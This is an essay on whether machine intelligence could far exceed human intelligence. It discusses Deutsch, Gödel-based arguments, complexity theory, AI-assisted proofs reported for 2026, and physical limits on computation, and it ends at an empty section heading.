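The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks machines could never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. He argues in *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, that a brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits on speed and memory, and that people can overcome those limits by adding hardware. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

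Deutsch applies this to concepts as well. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some truths may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, which readers debate in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper already do. If people lack something else, then they could never understand part of the world, and Deutsch considers that claim no better than belief in the supernatural. He concludes that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can, and that a true AGI would be one too.

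One reader answers that limits on how much a mind can hold become limits on what it can understand, because nobody has infinite memory and some theories will always be too large for a given mind. Another points out that following a procedure is different from understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, a person could carry out every step of an enormous calculation and still have no idea what the result meant. If the understanding belongs to the person and the notebook together, then only the combined system is universal.

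Even if Deutsch is right about everything people might eventually understand, machines could still far exceed them. Superintelligence is usually defined by performance, which depends on speed and memory. Deutsch himself says that many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. Adding hardware to people doesn't remove the difference, because Chalmers defines the human level by current human abilities and counts people with brain implants as artificial systems. If such people kept up with the best machines, they too would exceed the human level.

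Deutsch's own explanation of differences between people creates another difficulty for his view. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asks whether adults who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says that, except in cases of brain damage, they lack the right ideas and interests, which he compares to software. Patel doubts this, because identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores. But if Deutsch is right, software makes the difference between someone who struggles with a form and someone who founds a science, although both have the same range in principle. A machine could then have better software than any person, just as some people have better software than others.

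A similar view is that a superintelligence would do the same kinds of thinking as people, only with more speed and memory. This may be true, but such a machine would still be superhuman at thinking, as a crane is at lifting. Defending this view also takes more theory than defending the one it opposes. Anyone can observe that a machine solves problems people can't, but ruling out new kinds of thinking would require a list of every kind there is and a proof that the list is complete.

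### Whether a limit could be close above us

Walsh expects machines to surpass human intelligence, and in 2016 he thought this was 30 or 40 years away. But he warns against assuming that they will surpass it by much. He argues that we have no reason to think that people are at the limit of intelligence, or that the limit is far above them. He suggests that the complexity of intelligence itself may impose limits, in addition to those set by the laws of physics. His example is Dunbar's number, which puts the size of human social groups at between 100 and 250 stable relationships.

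This is a fair objection to anyone who infers "far above human level" from "above human level" without further argument. Dunbar's number isn't a very good example, though, because it comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. If the correlation reflects a real limit, that limit rises with brain size. It would restrict people, but not necessarily a machine with more memory for names and faces.

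Chalmers considers a related worry, that human intelligence might be like the top of a hill, where every small change leads downwards even though other hills are higher. Evolution could get stuck there because it works by small changes. Chalmers thinks this is less likely when a design can vary in a great many ways, since at least one may lead upwards. Engineers can also start again with a completely different design, as those who built chess programs did.

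How close human ability is to the limit probably depends on the task. Careful adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could beat them. Neither people nor machines can predict a fair coin toss better than chance. But machines far surpassed the best human players at chess and Go, which shows that centuries of human effort had not come close to the limit in those games. For Walsh to be right about intelligence in general, most of the tasks that people value would have to resemble noughts and crosses more than chess. That seems unlikely for science or engineering, where people still make discoveries that their predecessors missed. It is possible for some tasks, such as predicting elections, where much of the outcome may depend on chance.

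### What machines could do by December 2026

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Fox recalls earlier, stronger predictions that no machine would ever invent a logical proof or beat a top professional at Go, and both turned out to be false.

Mathematics is now the clearest example of machines surpassing people at something difficult. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a tight bound on how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. Mathematicians tried to prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof discovered with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists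 of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed it.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows what a mathematician and a machine can do together. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch accepts that an AI would pass his test for general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem. The Riemann proof would not satisfy this test, because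 it was Alpöge who had been drawn to the problem since his student days.

The length of the proof is relevant to Deutsch's claim about understanding. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at a hundred pages a day would take almost seven years. Deutsch could answer that a shorter explanation probably exists and that people will find it. Until they do, people know that the hypothesis is true without understanding why.

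The Riemann hypothesis was solved in 2026, and Williams writes that in September of that year OpenAI also released a solution to another famous problem, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers. They also mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs.

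Machines also do well at some large programming jobs. Examples from Genewein and colleagues include a 500,000-line program that AI helped translate into another programming language in under two weeks. In another of their examples, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs.

But a list of successes can leave out many failures, and this work still takes a lot of money and computing power. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. They add that a machine's abilities may be jagged, far above human level at one task and below it at another.

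Current models therefore resemble Machine B, which beat a person at some abilities and lost at others. They exceed people in some very demanding fields, and their builders achieved this without an agreed theory of intelligence. They do not yet meet Bostrom's definition, which requires exceeding people in practically every field, and they are even further from outperforming tens of thousands of experts at virtually everything.

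The clearest successes are in work that a computer can check. A proof checker can verify whether 17 million lines of argument are valid, and programmers can test whether a translated program behaves like the original. It is much harder to write a program that evaluates whether a research question is worth asking. If machines improve fastest where checking is easy, their builders may need a better account of what makes research good before machines surpass people at it. That account would cover only one kind of work, so it would be much easier to develop than a theory of intelligence.

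## Limits from logic and computation

A computer can check any formal proof, even one 17 million lines long, but no computer can determine for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists. Logicians discovered limits of this kind in the 1930s, and faster hardware does not remove them. Other problems are solvable in principle, but a computer would need longer than the sun will last to solve them. Such limits would count against the possibility of machines that exceed people only if they restricted machines more than people, or left little room for improvement above human level.

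### What no program can decide

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer, "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D runs H to find out what that program does with its own text as input. If the answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.
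3. Now run D on its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D loops. If H's answer is "runs forever", D stops.
4. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

Exotic physics probably wouldn't let a superintelligence compute anything that is uncomputable for today's machines. Fox argues that a quantum computer can simulate any physical system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. If so, a Turing machine could compute anything that nature can, including the result of throwing data into a black hole and decoding the radiation that comes out. A superintelligence could still compute some things faster than today's machines. Fox's claim is about physics, so a better theory of physics could overturn it.

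Like the theorem about recognising adders, this proof rules out only a method that works for every program, and people can still settle particular cases. For example, a program could search for a violation of the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it finds one. Until the proof of November 2026, nobody knew whether that program would ever stop. The proof implies that it runs forever.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 sets a closely related limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply step by step. Any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers neither proved nor disproved. The halting problem helps explain why. Suppose a system proved only truths, and for every program could prove either that it stops or that it doesn't. A computer could then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, by going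 through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it reached one that settled the question. So some program runs forever, but the system cannot prove that it does. A machine could add that fact as a new axiom, but the larger system would have a gap of its own.

### Whether human minds escape these limits

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and Roger Penrose later developed the argument. For any formal system F, Gödel constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas held that a person can see that G is true while a machine working by F's rules cannot prove it, so no machine can match the person.

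The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that Gödel proved only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, a person also has to know that F is consistent, and Lucas gives no good reason to think people could know this about a system that captured all their own mathematical reasoning. Such a system would be enormously complicated, and experts have been wrong about much simpler ones. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms that seemed obvious, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

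Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so the argument should concern what they would accept after careful reflection. But the argument would still require someone to know that those corrected beliefs are consistent, and machines can correct mistakes too. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a parallel case, roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Only Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but this doesn't make everyone else's mind superior to his.

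### Problems that take too long

If the only way to solve a problem with n yes-or-no choices is to try every combination, solving it takes up to 2^n steps. The table compares this with a method that takes n³ steps. The times assume 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

| n | n³ steps | 2^n steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10^15 | a thousandth of a second |
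| 100 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 300 | 27 million | 2 × 10^90 | 6 × 10^64 years |

The n³ method is tractable because its running time stays feasible as the problem grows. Exhaustive search is intractable, and better hardware barely helps. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a machine a billion times as fast could handle only about 30 more choices in the same time. A quantum computer could search 2^n combinations in about 2^(n/2) steps, but 300 choices would still take more than 10^19 years at the same speed.

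For many important problems, nobody knows whether a tractable method exists. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of someone at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy because it only requires looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying them all. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (n³ steps for an input of size n, for example), and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of problems, including this one, would give a fast method for everything in NP, so P would equal NP.

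Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for this belief in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Many people have looked for fast methods and failed, and a single success would make every problem in NP easy, which seems too good to be true. A proof that they differ would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including, as Fortnow notes, every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

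### Hard in the worst case, easy in practice

If P differs from NP, no fast method solves every case of these problems. But a fast method might still solve nearly every case anyone cares about. In 2006, for instance, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip design and proved it was the shortest, though there are far more possible routes than atoms in the universe.

Another example is SAT, which asks whether some setting of on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions. The usual programs for SAT set switches until they reach a contradiction, work out which choices caused it, and add a condition that rules out that combination. One contradiction can therefore eliminate a huge number of settings. Engineers routinely use these programs on problems with many thousands of switches, because real problems contain regularities that the hardest cases lack. Fortnow writes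 in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of practical problems that would still require P to equal NP.

Worst-case limits therefore allow for intelligence well beyond that of people. A system that noticed more regularities than people do could solve many more problems, even without a fast method for solving all of them.

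### The Unique Games result

When finding the best solution takes too long, people often settle for one that is nearly as good. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that finding a nearly optimal solution can be intractable too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as roughly the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

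In a unique game, each condition links two variables, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each choose 0, 1 or 2. Ben's number must be one more than Ann's, Cal's must be one more than Ben's, and Ann's must equal Cal's. No choice meets all three conditions, though some meet two. If one did meet all three, it would be easy to find by trying each value for Ann and working out the other two numbers. The conjecture concerns games where the conditions can't all be met. It states, for example, that if each variable has enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games where 99% of the conditions can hold at once from games where no more than 1% can. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP.

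OpenAI released an AI-discovered proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version in Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that it is therefore NP-hard to approximate many optimisation problems even slightly better than a standard technique does.

For example, suppose a museum needs a guard at one or both ends of every corridor and wants to hire as few guards as possible. A simple method is to pick any unguarded corridor, put a guard at each end, and repeat until every corridor is guarded. No two of the chosen corridors share an end, so any arrangement needs a separate guard for each of them. This method uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice as many guards as necessary. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing no more than 1.99 times as many as necessary is NP-hard.

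A similar problem is to divide people into two teams that separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's papers also include a proof for this problem that does not use the conjecture.

If P differs from NP, no reasoner of any kind has a fast method that guarantees a better result for every museum than the method people already have, which is simple enough to carry out on a floor plan. But the limit applies only to guarantees, so a machine could still find the best arrangement for a particular museum where a person would hire too many guards.

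Some limits do not depend on whether P equals NP. Aaronson reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that in November 2026 OpenAI proved that the arithmetic needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as about n^2.25. OpenAI had published a method that fast only in October, and the best previous one took about n^2.37. For tables with a million rows, the new method is five to six times faster, ignoring constant factors. So people had come fairly close to the limit on this task without reaching it.

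### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists can also be wrong about where the limits are. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three switches in each condition. They hypothesized that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps for n switches. More than 800 papers assumed this or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

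On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new method replaces the exponent cn with a constant multiple of n log log n/√log n. As n grows, this shrinks as a fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any positive c. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. OpenAI's covers a slightly slower running time than its paper, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are now examining OpenAI's proof, and other computer scientists have written simpler versions.

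The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant were 1, the exponent would be 97% of n for a million switches and still 66% of n for 2^100 switches. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method beats exhaustive search only above 10^10,000 switches. Fortnow predicts that no version will ever outperform the SAT programs engineers already use. The result also doesn't give a faster method for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting it as 3-SAT adds too many switches.

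P could still differ from NP, since 3-SAT may be intractable without being as hard as the hypothesis implied. After the refutation, Aaronson lowered his confidence that P differs from NP, from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% in November, when both companies proved an algebraic version of the claim, as he recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The limit on hiring guards is therefore very probably real, but it depends on P differing from NP, which nobody has proved.

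### Whether learning to be human-like is intractable

A theorem from 2024 seems to limit AI more directly. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no one can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She wants a program of limited length, which only has to be appreciably better than random choice at responding as a person might.

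The proof shows that Ingenia's method could be used to solve a problem known to be hard. A computer is given example inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either some short program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the computer must find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that an efficient method for this would lead to efficient randomised methods for every problem in NP, which few theorists think possible.

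Suppose Ingenia's method were efficient. Someone could give it Hirahara's examples as if they were human behaviour, then test the resulting program on new examples. The program would beat chance if and only if a perfect program existed, so an efficient method for Ingenia's task would also solve Hirahara's problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI may be possible in principle but that building it this way is intractable, and that the systems companies produce in the near future will be "decoys".

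Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every possible source of examples, but Ingenia needs a method that works for one source, human behaviour. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that such data are hard to learn from, and take into account that each learning system favours some patterns over others.

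This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about people. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so replacing "what people do" with "which photographs show cats" would give an equally valid theorem, yet machines learned to recognise cats years ago. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about how the work grows as situations become more complex, so no finite list of successes refutes it. That is true, but for the same reason the theorem gives little indication of whether the work is feasible for situations as complex as those people face.

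Guerzhoy's point does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn, because something produced by a short program can still be hard to learn. Hirahara's problem is hard even though a short program may lie behind the examples. Encrypted messages also come from a short program and a key, yet they look random to anyone without the key. Parts of human behaviour could be like this, but language models already predict much of what people write far better than chance, which suggests that a lot of human behaviour is not like this. Even if nobody could reproduce human behaviour from data, a superintelligence would not have to behave like a person.

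### Intelligence with limited resources

It seems odd to define intelligence as always finding the best answer if that answer often takes too long to find. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that theories of rational choice should take account of what people can know and calculate. In one of his examples, someone selling a house sets an acceptable price instead of working out the chance of every possible offer. They take the first offer that reaches that price, and lower the price if none does. Simon called this satisficing. How well it works depends on the housing market as well as the seller.

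Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made a related idea precise in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). An agent is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment. They use the example of a machine that sorts letters as they pass on a conveyor belt. Suppose that three programs can read the addresses:

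| Program | Time per letter | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01 seconds | 80% |
| Medium | 0.1 seconds | 95% |
| Large | 1 second | 99% |

If a letter passes every 0.2 seconds, the medium program is the best of the three, because the large one would miss most of the letters. On a machine five times as fast, the large program would take 0.2 seconds and become the best.

Finding the best program is usually too difficult, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well on sufficiently complex problems as the best program does on the original machine. This makes some general designs possible. Suppose an agent doesn't know when it will have to answer. It can work on the problem for one second, start again with a plan that takes two seconds, then four, then eight, and keep the latest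 answer. If someone interrupts it after 30 seconds, it has the answer from the eight-second plan and is still working on the 16-second one. A machine four times as fast would have finished the plan that takes the original machine 32 seconds. If longer plans give better answers, its answer is at least as good as the one the original machine could have given had it known the deadline.

Bounded optimality provides some of the structural constraint that Negarestani asks for. A program has to run within the machine's speed and memory, which excludes AIXI, since it is uncomputable, and Block's table, which is too large to store. But this constraint sets no upper limit on performance. A faster machine with more memory can run every program the slower one can, so its best program does at least as well on the same tasks.

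Legg and Hutter had good reason to leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. A thermostat might use its few parts perfectly, while a machine that wasted half its computing power could still outperform every human scientist. Bounded optimality is better suited to comparing designs on the same hardware than to assessing claims about superintelligence.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They ask which mental strategy best balances good results against the time and effort it takes, given what a brain can do. This can explain some apparent mistakes, such as the way people often start an estimate from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. Suppose the first guess is wrong by 40 and each adjustment halves the error. If an adjustment is worth the effort only when it removes an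 error of at least 4, a person should make three and stop with an error of 5, because a fourth would remove only 2.5. If a machine's adjustments took so little effort that removing an error of 0.1 justified each one, it should make eight and stop with an error of about 0.16. Both would be using their resources as well as they could, but the machine's estimate would be about thirty times as accurate.

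## Limits from physics

Physics limits how many steps a machine can take and how little energy it can use to take them. Every computer needs energy to run, space to store information and time to send signals between its parts, and physicists have calculated limits on all three. These limits hold for any design, including those nobody has thought of yet, so they are a promising place to look for a maximum level of intelligence. But they are limits on computation, and a machine can do a great deal of computing without being intelligent.

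### The energy needed to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

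Seth Lloyd's 2000 survey, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why erasing information takes energy. Under the basic laws of physics, two different states never become one. When a machine resets a memory cell to 0, the cell no longer shows whether it held 0 or 1, so that difference must survive somewhere else. Usually it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

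A computing step loses information if its input can't always be worked out from its output. AND loses information because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs. NOT doesn't, because it only turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The mathematician John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every step must dissipate energy, but Landauer found that only the steps that lose information must.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could work without erasing any information. One gate that makes this possible has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, which stay unchanged, so no information is lost. Intermediate results would pile up, but the machine could copy out its answer and then run every step backwards to clear them. Landauer's principle therefore sets a minimum on the energy used to erase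 information, but not on the energy used to compute.

Ordinary chips erase bits as they run, and they use far more than the minimum energy to do so. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts the energy of one switching operation at about 10^−17 joules, a few thousand times the limit. A calculation erases many bits, so Takahashi estimates that even ideal hardware of this kind would use about 10^−18 joules per calculation. At that efficiency, 20 watts would power 2 × 10^19 calculations a second, about 2,000 times Takahashi's estimate for the brain, and a one-gigawatt data centre could match the calculation speed of 100 billion brains.

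The factor of 2,000 is the least certain of these numbers, because nobody knows how many calculations a brain performs, or whether "calculation" is the right unit for what neurons do. If the brain performs thousands of times more calculations than assumed here, a machine that erased bits would need more power than a brain to match it. A machine could still be supplied with that power, since it isn't limited to the energy a person gets from food.

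### Speed, storage and distance

Energy also limits speed. Hans Bremermann proposed a limit of this kind in the 1960s, though critics said he had misread the uncertainty principle. A later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin has a firmer basis. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds). It can therefore perform at most 4E/h operations a second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule.

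Lloyd calculates the maximum computing speed of a kilogram of matter by counting all the energy in its mass. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Rearranging the machine wouldn't raise this total. If engineers divided the energy equally among a thousand processors, each would run at a thousandth of the speed.

Nobody expects to build this computer, because running it would require controlling as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb releases. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will reach the limits. An ordinary laptop falls far short because nearly all its energy remains in the mass of its particles instead of being used to compute, and because it uses billions of electrons to represent one bit. But small quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the formula allows for the energy involved.

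The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain, this is about 2 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, notes that only black holes reach the bound. For a kilogram of less extreme matter in a litre, Lloyd estimates about 10^31 bits. Bennett's theory of hardware and intelligence left open how many distinctions a physical body could make, and these formulas at least show that the number is finite.

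A fast nerve signal takes about 2 milliseconds to cross a brain, and light travels 600 kilometres in that time. But delays grow with size, even in a machine that signals with light. In a machine as wide as the Earth, a signal from one side to the other and its reply would take about 85 milliseconds, which is close to the brain's usual response time. Between parts as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, the same exchange would take more than 16 minutes.

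Takahashi points out that a machine could respond faster by stationing copies of itself in distant places, but the copies might then disagree. If the link between the Earth and Mars failed, the copy on Mars would have to wait or act on information that might be out of date. Distance would also delay the exchange of reasons that Negarestani requires of thinkers. A community spread across a continent could trade dozens of messages a second, while one spread across the solar system could wait hours for a reply.

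The table compares these limits with rough figures for a brain. The storage figure assumes that each of 100 trillion connections holds 100 bits, which is only a guess.

| | Physical limit | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second (1 kg) | 5 × 10^50 | 10^16 |
| Bits stored (brain-sized sphere) | 2 × 10^42 | 10^16 |
| Distance a signal covers in 2 milliseconds | 600 km | 20 cm |
| Calculations a second on 20 watts, with erasing | 2 × 10^19 | 10^16 |

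Even if the figures for the brain's operations and storage were a million times too low, both limits would still be at least 10^20 times higher.

### From computation to intelligence

These numbers imply some ceiling on intelligence. A limited region with limited energy can hold only so many bits, so the number of distinguishable machines that could be built there is finite. At least one of them must have the highest score on any fixed measure of intelligence. The physical limit on raw computation is far above what the brain performs.

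These limits don't show that the ceiling on intelligence is as far above people as the ceiling on computation is. A kilogram of rock has as much energy in its mass as Lloyd's computer, so the same limit applies to it. Lloyd holds that all physical systems process information, so on his view the rock is already processing a great deal of it, but it can't add 27 and 15. The limits concern how many operations matter can perform. They don't cover which operations it performs or in what order, which is the organisation that Negarestani asks about.

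Extra computing can help very little if a machine uses it badly. In chess, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play needs 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. With 10^34 times as much, roughly the gap between the brain and Lloyd's limit, it could look only 22 moves further. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Chess programs improved mainly because programmers found ways to ignore most lines and to judge a position without playing it out.

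*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites an estimate by Lloyd that the universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations in its history. If all of them had gone into a brute-force search, they would have been about enough to try every combination of 400 yes-or-no choices.

The physical limits on computing are high, which is good evidence against the objection that machines will run out of computing power somewhere near the level of the brain. But we can't infer much from them about how intelligent machines could become, because that depends on how well the best possible program would use the computing power, and nobody knows what that program is.

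### Attempts to define intelligence in physical terms

Several researchers have tried to close this gap by defining intelligence partly in terms of energy. If they succeeded, Landauer's principle might directly limit intelligence.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides the power a system uses by a score for its intelligence. In *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), the score is a weighted average of performance on a finite list of tasks, a cut-down version of the Legg-Hutter measure. Suppose one machine scores 0.8 and uses 400 watts, while another scores 0.6 and uses 60. The first needs 500 watts per unit of intelligence and the second only 100, so the less capable machine has the better ratio. Landauer's principle implies that if a task requires a system to erase a certain number of bits a second, the system needs at least kT ln 2 joules for each bit, multiplied by a factor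 for the imperfections of its hardware. This sets the minimum power needed for a given performance, which a larger power supply can meet.

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) measure learning and control separately. They measure learning by how many new bits a system stores about the structure of its surroundings for each joule it uses. A robot that learned whether to turn left or right at each of 20 junctions in a maze would gain 20 bits. They measure control by how much a system's actions can affect what it later senses. A robot that could reliably bring about any of four outcomes would have 2 bits of control.

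Landauer's principle caps the learning measure at about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature under certain conditions, most importantly that the system must reuse its memory. A robot with an endless supply of blank memory could copy what it learned by reversible steps and give off almost no heat. But preparing blank memory takes energy, just as charging a battery does, so Takahashi and Hayashi insist on counting that energy too.

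This physical bound applies to efficiency. A learner running on 20 watts could acquire more than 10^21 bits per second without exceeding it, so it can't be what stops people from learning faster. The scores also depend on what counts as structure in a particular test, and a system that has learned a lot about its surroundings may still achieve nothing there.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system brings about per unit of information it irreversibly processes. Fagan subtracts whatever would have happened anyway, so a bystander gets no credit for a landslide. Someone who presses a button to open a floodgate does get credit for what the water does, if that was the goal. The measure captures something real about intelligence, since clever people often achieve a lot with a small, well-chosen action. But it's hard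 to see how to compare the floodgate operator with a mathematician, whose proof brings about almost no physical work. And since the measure is a ratio, a high score doesn't require a wide range of abilities.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, compares these three proposals and objects that none identifies which internal structure is useful. In a simple example, two switches are each up or down at random, and only the first determines which action is correct. One agent learns to follow the first switch, another memorises the correct action for all four combinations, and a third remembers only the second switch.

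The first two agents both act correctly every time, and each stores one useful bit. But the memoriser also stores a useless bit and, on Djordjevic's assumptions about how many bits each design erases, uses 50% more energy to learn. When Djordjevic varied the number of irrelevant details, the rule learner coped with every environment, but the memoriser coped with only 54%. The memoriser is a tiny version of Block's lookup table, so the comparison shows fairly precisely what is wrong with such tables.

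This is probably the physical definition closest to Negarestani's structural constraint. A system must keep information about what matters and discard the rest, but physics doesn't determine what matters. Djordjevic accepts that someone has to choose the goal and the range of environments, as with Legg and Hutter's formula. Djordjevic also measures capability separately from efficiency, as the average chance of success across those environments. That average can't exceed 100%, just as nobody can get more than full marks in an exam.

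*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) starts from the premise that any physical agent has finite memory, finite computing power and a finite flow of information from outside. Such an agent can't treat each observation as unique. It has to group observations, for instance by treating every view of a cup as a cup. Even a camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10^30 possible images. If all were equally likely, the chance of seeing any image twice in a billion looks would be about 1 in 2.5 trillion, and an agent that never sees the same thing twice can't learn what usually follows it.

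That argument is convincing, but Li also tries to derive the need for symbols and logic from Landauer's principle. An agent's power supply limits how many bits it can erase in a given time. Li postulates that this limit, called the Semantic Constant, also caps the complexity of any single step in the agent's thinking. Li argues that to model a complicated world within the limit, an agent must break that world into discrete parts that it can recombine, as a language does.

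The numbers don't support this. For a 20-watt brain and a step that lasts a tenth of a second, the constant is about 7 × 10^20 bits. That is tens of thousands of times the brain's entire memory on the earlier guess, so the limit could hardly force anyone to think in words. The number of bits a step erases also differs from the step's complexity. The instruction "clear the memory" is very simple, but it erases everything. Negarestani reaches a similar conclusion about language through a different argument, and Li's argument adds little support to that conclusion. Li's argument also doesn't establish a maximum level of ability, because the constant rises with the power supply.

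### Limits set by the world

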